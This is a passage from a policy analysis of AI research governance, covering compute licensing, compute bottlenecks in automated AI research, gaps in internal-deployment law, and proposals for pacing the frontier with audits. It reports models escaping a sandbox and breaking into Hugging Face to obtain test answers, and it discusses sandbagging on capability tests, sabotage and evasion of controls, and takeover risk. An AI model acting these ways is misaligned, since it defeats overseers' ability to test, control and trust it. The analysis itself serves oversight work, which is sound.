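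A licence for a single run would miss all of this unless its conditions stayed attached to the model, with a duty to report major changes and an expiry date, and similar conditions applied to the company's other research. The Sanders–Casar ban on precursor traits attaches to the system itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across many domains. In principle, those rules cover a jump in capability after approval, but someone would have to notice it within days, and the first people to know would also be the people facing prison.

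### Objections to licensing

Regulators can't reliably predict a model's abilities from a training plan. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately forecast the model's average prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but some specific abilities remained hard to predict. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat the first approval as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to licensing as a whole, because it makes an early review more valuable, and the regulator can still check security before training and test the model as it develops.

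Expertise is a harder problem, because the regulator would compete for staff with companies that pay far more and would have to make decisions while an expensive cluster sat idle. AISI's inference tests show that a government can hire people able to evaluate frontier models, and outside auditors could do some of the work. The workload depends heavily on the threshold. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecasts, a small regulator could review every new model near the frontier but would struggle to review every model above 10^25 FLOP. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, understaffing would also prolong the pause, so slow hiring could stop advanced AI development for years even if the government never decided to stop it for that long.

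Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead, which is why Altman's support for it in 2023 made some people suspicious. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute for a final run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so an application that cost several million would be a serious burden on a start-up. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same application would cost less than 1% of the compute bill. The objection is therefore quite strong against a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP and fairly weak against one near the frontier. Public funding for safety tests would help smaller applicants, though incumbents would still have more lawyers and more experience with applications.

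ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar announcement by warning that the country would lose medical advances, research and productivity. That criticism applies more to a ban or an open-ended pause than to a review lasting a few weeks. Foreign competition is a problem for a short review as well as for a ban or pause. An American licence would cover many of the world's largest runs, but China has about two million H100-equivalents, and a twentieth of them could perform 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

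Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on an international ban. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Barnett expects almost any lasting restraint to require rival states to verify each other's compliance. A domestic licence can still reduce the risk of an accident at home, which is most of the danger if the leading developers are American. In a multipolar world, its main use is to build up the inspectors and records that a later agreement would need.

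Licensing training runs does little about gradual harm, because a bank can hand its lending decisions to an approved model, or a ministry can let one draft its policies, without starting a new run. The regulator could add conditions on use, but it would then be regulating banks and ministries, and it couldn't learn from reviewing a training plan which of their decisions to protect.

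## Judging whether compute limits would slow automated AI research

Licensing training runs would leave most of a developer's research compute unregulated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and unreleased models. If AI systems take over the research, a sudden jump in capabilities would probably begin in that 90%. A government could limit this compute too, but nobody knows how much that would slow the research, and the main attempt to find out produced two opposite answers.

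### The feedback loop

Suppose a company builds AI that can do its researchers' jobs. The company runs many copies, which find a more efficient algorithm. The same chips can now run more copies, or smarter ones, which find the next improvement sooner. If this cycle keeps speeding up without new chips, it is a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Automated AI research could start with the equivalent of millions of researchers, whereas the leading AI companies now employ thousands. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that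 expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models.

Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Twenty million researchers would often duplicate each other's work, and they would soon use up the easy ideas. Some steps also take a fixed time, such as a three-month training run.

Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Each time research effort doubles, software efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^r. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers that can be run. So if r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

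More precisely, r is λ divided by β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery and β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated both from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β, or 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks. After 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

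These estimates of r are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the apparent return to research may be a return to added compute, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. Most leave out improvements in post-training, for example. Economists have also tested the formula only where growth was a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

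The 17-month calculation also assumes that AI researchers never run short of compute for their experiments, which is the most important assumption for anyone considering limits on compute.

### Adding experiments to the calculation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort, F, as the product of two inputs: experiment compute, K, and labour, L, which can be human or AI. They combine them with a standard formula from economics:

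F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, adding labour without adding compute produces no extra research, just as hiring more drivers without buying more taxis produces no extra trips. When σ is high, a lab that is short of chips can compensate with more thought, perhaps by choosing its experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

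If σ is below 1, research with a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. The figures below follow a calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which gives compute and labour equal weights.

| σ | Maximum speed of AI software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
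| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

How much a shortage of compute would slow automated AI research depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for compute. One estimate of σ for labour and machinery in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, it would limit research to about six times its present speed.

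When σ = 1, there is no maximum, but a fixed supply of compute still slows progress, and r has to be well above 1 for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute therefore has a weight of two thirds, r would have to exceed 3, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. An r above 1 is enough only when σ is also above 1.

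### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and a company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. For every 1% that compute fell in price relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58.

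Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which the input is the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, so the price of each one rose faster than wages, even though the price of a single operation fell. This model gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for drivers and taxis.

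The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms relieve the shortage of compute, because a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If experiments have to match the capability of the frontier model, that gain disappears, because the lab also uses the better algorithms to make the frontier model more capable.

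The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate at the start of this section implies that research compute was instead about nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio has little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both results could be wrong, especially the one for frontier experiments, because using a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed.

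The result of 2.58 is also more fragile than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. If σ is below 1, even slightly, research has a maximum speed. Both later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes these findings as "inconclusive".

Forethought's most persuasive reason to doubt a tight bottleneck is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Labs were also hiring quickly then, so extra people may have compensated for the missing experiments. That would have been impossible at σ = 0, the most extreme version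 of the bottleneck, so the history is evidence against that version.

Forethought also points out that economists' estimates come from adding more workers, while an intelligence explosion would involve smarter and faster ones. The estimates typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI might change it by a factor of a million. This gives good reason to distrust the figure from manufacturing, though it doesn't show whether that figure is too high or too low. Forethought guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, in which case limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware despite the bottleneck.

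### Which input to cap

The value of σ determines which kind of compute a government should limit. Suppose AI labour is abundant, so that a lab has 1 unit of experiment compute and 100 units of AI labour, weighted equally. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L), which gives F = 1.98. Halving the experiment compute reduces F to 0.995, a fall of about 50%. Halving the AI labour reduces it to 1.96, a fall of about 1%.

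At σ = 2, the formula becomes F = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², which is 30.25. Halving the experiment compute now reduces F by only 5%, while halving the labour reduces it by 46%.

| σ | Halve experiment compute | Halve AI labour | Halve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50% | −1% | −50% |
| 1 | −29% | −29% | −50% |
| 2 | −5% | −46% | −50% |

A cap on experiments would be very effective if σ is 0.5 and almost useless if it is 2. The reverse is true of a cap on running AI researchers. A government that doesn't know σ can cap total compute instead. In this formula, halving both inputs halves research effort whatever σ is. The developer can't reduce that loss by redividing the remaining compute if its original division was already the best available. It also can't escape a total cap by moving chips from one use to the other.

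The choice of σ matters much less while AI labour is scarce. If the lab has 1 unit of each input, halving either one reduces its research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and 27% at σ = 2. A rule that seems to work at today's level of automation could therefore stop working once automated researchers outnumber human ones.

Any fixed cap on AI labour also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which cancels out a cap that had halved their number. At the doubling time Chan and colleagues use, this takes 4.5 months. Whether a cap on experiments weakens in the same way depends on whether small experiments are good enough, which is still unsettled.

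### How much compute past discoveries needed

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to make the discoveries that frontier models depend on. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the number of operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware used.

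Many of the discoveries took little compute. Developing the transformer took one machine with eight GPUs and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of its top speed could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to check. Some of these nine did need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

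Barnett then asked which of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap of eight H100s, the contents of a single server, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries. This is a problem for compute governance in a multipolar world, where followers could keep improving their algorithms on hardware too small for satellites to detect.

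But discoveries increasingly need more compute. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Caps at that level might slow progress, but they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

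The study understates how much compute research needs in some ways and probably overstates it in others. Papers report the experiments that worked, so the figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale. But the researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would probably have run smaller experiments, abandoned bad ones earlier and looked for ideas that needed less testing. The study also leaves out post-training innovations and any that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and these may have needed more compute or less.

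Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs was much larger at greater scale. Its inventors needed only eight GPUs, but they could not have measured with those how much it would improve a frontier model. A lab with capped compute might therefore still have the ideas but take longer to find out which ones matter.

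More importantly for automated research, people made these discoveries, so Barnett's caps would have restricted their experiments but not the number of researchers. If AI systems do the research, a cap on total compute limits the researchers too, because the same eight H100s would have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The study therefore probably understates the effect of a total cap on a fully automated lab, although the lab could go back to employing people.

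### Measurements from 2026

Most of the new evidence is about labour. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

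OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of their research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in 25% of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users.

These measurements show that AI labour is quickly becoming more capable, which makes σ more important, but they don't establish its value. An agent that finishes a day's programming in an hour may still have to wait a week for chips to test the result.

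Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment.

A compute bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of human attention. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so Google DeepMind was far from the fully automated lab in the theory. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His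 claim may be compatible with the October report, since help from AI could be keeping progress steady while ideas get harder to find. But the report included measurements and the interview is one executive's judgement, so the report deserves more weight for now.

*TasteVal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the test measured how well participants designed experiments and interpreted results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14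 months before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much one model, Claude Opus 5.0, thought during its research. The more tokens it generated, the less experiment compute it needed. Making it think longer between experiments, beyond its highest normal setting, raised its estimated efficiency by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. If the effect is real, the model was substituting labour for compute, which is impossible at σ = 0.

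All of these experiments ran on a single chip, with problems that had clear scores and could be scored quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the 540 submissions that the study classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did the human experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore suggests that a tight bottleneck is less likely for small experiments, but it can't show whether the results of such experiments hold for a model trained on 100,000 chips, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

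Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop instead of estimating σ. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, and that figure has been rising lately. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are hard to interpret. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

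The threshold is uncertain too. The 15% figure corresponds to a return to research of about 1. If the return were 1.5, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would be about 10%, and the present loop would be very close to it.

Jaffe and Sherburn add improvements in choosing experiments to this calculation. In a fully automated lab, the loop would then sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They describe these results as naive extrapolations, but the calculation suggests that the need for experiments and the need for people can each increase how much the other slows research. A government's limits on compute might therefore cause more delay while companies still depend on human researchers than after they have replaced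 them.

### Getting a better answer

The companies could settle much of this cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If managers expect little from either alone but a lot from both, σ is probably low. A company could run a stronger test by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and AI labour and comparing what they achieve. This would be expensive, but far easier for a company running thousands of AI agents than for one that had to reassign human staff.

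Regulators could also require companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Chan and colleagues recommend. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI for research. OpenAI has since disclosed that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, more than twice the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work at the $119 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn assume. One company's figure for one month isn't enough to estimate σ. Several years of such figures from each large developer would be better data than Whitfill and Wu had, and a regulator could start collecting them before deciding whether to impose any cap.

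## Limiting the compute developers use for internal AI research

Before a regulator could cap the compute that goes into AI research, it would need to know how companies use AI internally, and current law does little to provide that information. Most rules on frontier AI apply when a company releases a model or trains a very large one. A company can follow all of these rules and still use its best model to develop the next one for months with almost no outside scrutiny.

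In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models broke in to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

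### Gaps in the law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Hawley's federal bill as they stood in January 2026. All four had gaps, though in different places.

The EU's AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", which probably includes a developer using its own coding agent in Europe. Kwon and Casper, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, conclude that the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. Nobody has tested this reading yet. In any case, a developer must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures.

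California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The states receive quarterly summaries without the underlying test results. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides whether any of those changes was big enough to disclose.

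Hawley's bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which companies to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, though registration doesn't identify the models they run.

These gaps matter more because the internal version of a model is often the riskier one. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. As one remedy, they discuss limiting how much inference compute a company can spend on a new model before the full safety rules apply. Such a limit would be hard to evade, but it might not track risk closely.

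### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in Zvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow frontier AI research, including technology and rules, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

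The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter. In an early tally that Zvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

The letter is good evidence that many people who can see the internal research are worried about it, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept a real limit, because signing it carried no commitments. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter too soft and doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Fist and colleagues object that "pacing" could mean almost any policy.

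OpenAI paused its own training after the break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A longer pause is much harder for one company, because its competitors would carry on. In September, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a joint framework that outsiders could verify. They argue that the companies can act faster than governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, a problem that one of the letter's signatories at OpenAI also raised.

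### Reporting how far AI has taken over research

Any limit on internal research needs a measure of how much of it AI is doing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen. Six of the more useful ones for a regulator are:

| Indicator | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Split of compute among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | More internal use may mean more automated research | Customer demand also changes the split, and companies may classify jobs differently |
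| Compute as a share of research spending | The share should rise as AI replaces staff | A big training run or dearer chips would also raise it |
| Number of researchers in each team | Staff may shrink as AI takes over | Numbers may hold up while one essential task still needs people |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from writing code to checking AI's code | Hours say little about the quality of the checking |
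| Actions AI may take without approval | Where nobody reviews the AI's decisions | Staff may ignore the written rules |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage or evade controls | A growing need for oversight | Successful concealment lowers the count |

Most of these figures describe automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, people might still be the bottleneck. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures.

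In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures to officials and independent auditors. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. Fist and colleagues would leave most technical disclosures voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management. Voluntary reporting is probably enough to study the trend, but it isn't enough to enforce a cap, since a company close to the limit would have the strongest reason to keep its figures private.

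Two bills from the summer of 2026 contain provisions that would increase oversight of internal AI research without limiting it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require confidential reports on the risks of internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' figures on AI-driven development, including how much work AI completes without human review, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

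Chan and colleagues list several possible ways to restrict developers' internal AI research. A government could allow automated research to continue only if the company monitors it well, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also arrange with data centres in advance how to pause particular research jobs. Their paper doesn't work out the details of any of these options.

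### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project a week after the open letter, makes more detailed proposals. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. This would stop all frontier training. Companies might prepare by generating a lot of training data, and human engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce something less drastic.

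The next proposal sets minimum shares. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. For a developer with a million H100-equivalents that had previously divided them evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, the change would be:

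| Use | Before | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | Part of the 500,000 for research | 250,000 |
| Capabilities research, including training | Most of the 500,000 for research | 50,000 |

Even after this severe cut, 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The company could therefore still train a model above California's threshold every quarter, but it would have no compute left for experiments or for running AI researchers.

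A percentage cap also becomes less restrictive as the company buys more chips. If its stock grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, the same rate as the world's, the 5% share would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in about two years and five months, as much as the company used for all its research before the rule. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure capabilities, including those of unreleased models, and adjust the shares. An absolute cap on research compute would deal with growth more directly.

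The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research. A method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more useful. If a company has to publish its code and results, it pays for all the compute while its competitors share the benefits, so it has little reason to present capabilities research as safety research.

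But a company that must publish everything may avoid running safety experiments on its production models, which are the experiments that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve some redactions, such as details of a model's design. It would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked.

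### What an auditor would check

An auditor would start with the developer's total compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the auditor could get this figure from cloud companies' bills, which the developer doesn't control. For a company that owns its data centres, the auditor would need a chip registry or a site visit.

Sorting jobs into research and customer service is harder, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, then count that work as customer service. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on records of customers' use. To check compliance, the auditor would have to inspect the sources of training data as well as the use of chips.

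A company might also move research to an affiliate, or make its models do badly on capability tests so that the government wouldn't tighten the limits on research compute. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on research tasks and having AI review the company's records for signs that it trained the model to fail.

Companies already track their compute closely to control costs, so the auditor wouldn't need to build an accounting system. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a cluster and other software that labels the logs of AI agents. A company could falsify those records, but many employees would probably have to know about it. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough, though it would prefer auditors to have the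 same access as privileged employees.

### An age limit on research models

Instead of limiting compute, the government could allow companies to use an AI model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows almost sixfold in nine months. If the best model could handle 27-hour tasks, researchers would have to use one that could handle tasks of about five hours.

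The rule would also slow the feedback loop directly, because a new model couldn't help build its successor for nine months, however capable it was. This would delay when an AI could sabotage research or give the next model its own goals. If the company released the model in the meantime, the public would have it before the company's own researchers could use it. In a shorter version of the IFP argument, Fist and Khan write that companies now appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release.

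People who doubt that AI research will accelerate have less reason to oppose this rule, because they would expect it to do little harm. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing the age limit or the compute shares, not both, although a company subject to the age limit could still be required to meet the minimum for safety research.

An auditor would have to decide what counts as AI research, including whether it covers an engineer asking the newest model to repair a cluster's networking software. A company could also get better work without a newer model by giving an old one better tools or a larger inference budget. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

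### A ceiling on assessed risk

In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits danger directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

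A company could then lower its score by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to tamper with its successor. Neither step would count if the score were based on compute shares.

The suggested limit is a takeover risk of about 1% per company per month. The figure comes from an example in which an unrestrained transition from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover. In the example, regulation reduces that risk to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. But if three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, and the regulation is meant to make the transition take longer than 18 months. If the transition took 30 months, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the combined risk at 40%.

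Even 0.6% is an enormous risk, as the AI Futures Project admits of its own figure. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators can also study past crashes, but nobody has data on AI takeovers. Assessors would be judging the risk under heavy pressure from companies, so this ceiling seems more useful as a supplement to a measurable rule than as a replacement.

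### How much time the limits would gain, and when

The AI Futures Project used the median assumptions of two of its forecasters to model the effect of the 70% and 25% minimums, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute, raising the effective share for capabilities to 10%. Most of the delay from the minimums came at relatively low levels of capability, whereas the age limit allowed faster progress early on and slowed it more later.

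A rough calculation with Chan and colleagues' figures shows why. In their example of fully automated research, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Suppose that the shares reduce effective research compute from 50% of the total to 10%, and that progress slows in proportion. Every doubling then takes five times as long:

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Time gained |
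|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 22.5 months | 18 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |

These ignore new chips and the other limits on research, so they aren't forecasts. But the pattern is a serious problem for fixed shares, because extra time is most valuable near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and also most able to help with safety research. The age limit has a better pattern because it restricts research more as progress speeds up. When efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a nine-month-old model is only two doublings behind. If progress began to accelerate toward a doubling every two weeks, the delay would prevent the newest models from driving it.

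The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favour trying milder limits immediately.

### China, favouritism and lost benefits

The most common objection is that an American limit would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if those companies stopped, because its developers learn so much from American models. It also argues that racing is less useful than it looks as long as American companies can't stop a foreign state from stealing their models.

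The point about theft is valid, but a year's margin is small. In the calculation above, fixed shares would use up 18 months on the first doubling alone. A government acting without China would therefore do better to start with mild limits and save most of its lead for the later stages. Gaining several years would require an international agreement.

A government could also abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that it might slow research at every company except a favourite. The US government already has a lot of discretion. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, with few published rules. Fixed shares and age limits are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company and an exception would be easy to see. Risk assessments leave more room for bias, which would be hard to prove.

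Fist and colleagues worry most about losing the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Their version of pacing would therefore apply only above a threshold of severe risk and rely on incentives. The minimum shares would instead require developers to move compute to customers and safety work. In the example above, outside customers would immediately get 40% more compute but would wait longer for better models.

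Under the gradual threat model, that extra 40% is a drawback, because 200,000 additional H100-equivalents serving businesses and governments would speed up the handover of work to AI. A rule that treats serving outside customers as the safe use of compute could make a sudden takeover less likely but speed up the gradual loss of human influence.

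## Using inference compute to measure how much work is delegated to AI

No government has a good measure of how quickly people are handing work to AI. Total inference compute is a candidate, because AI can't do any work without it and fairly few companies supply most of it. But converting compute into an amount of work takes several steps, and the last ones are largely guesswork.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

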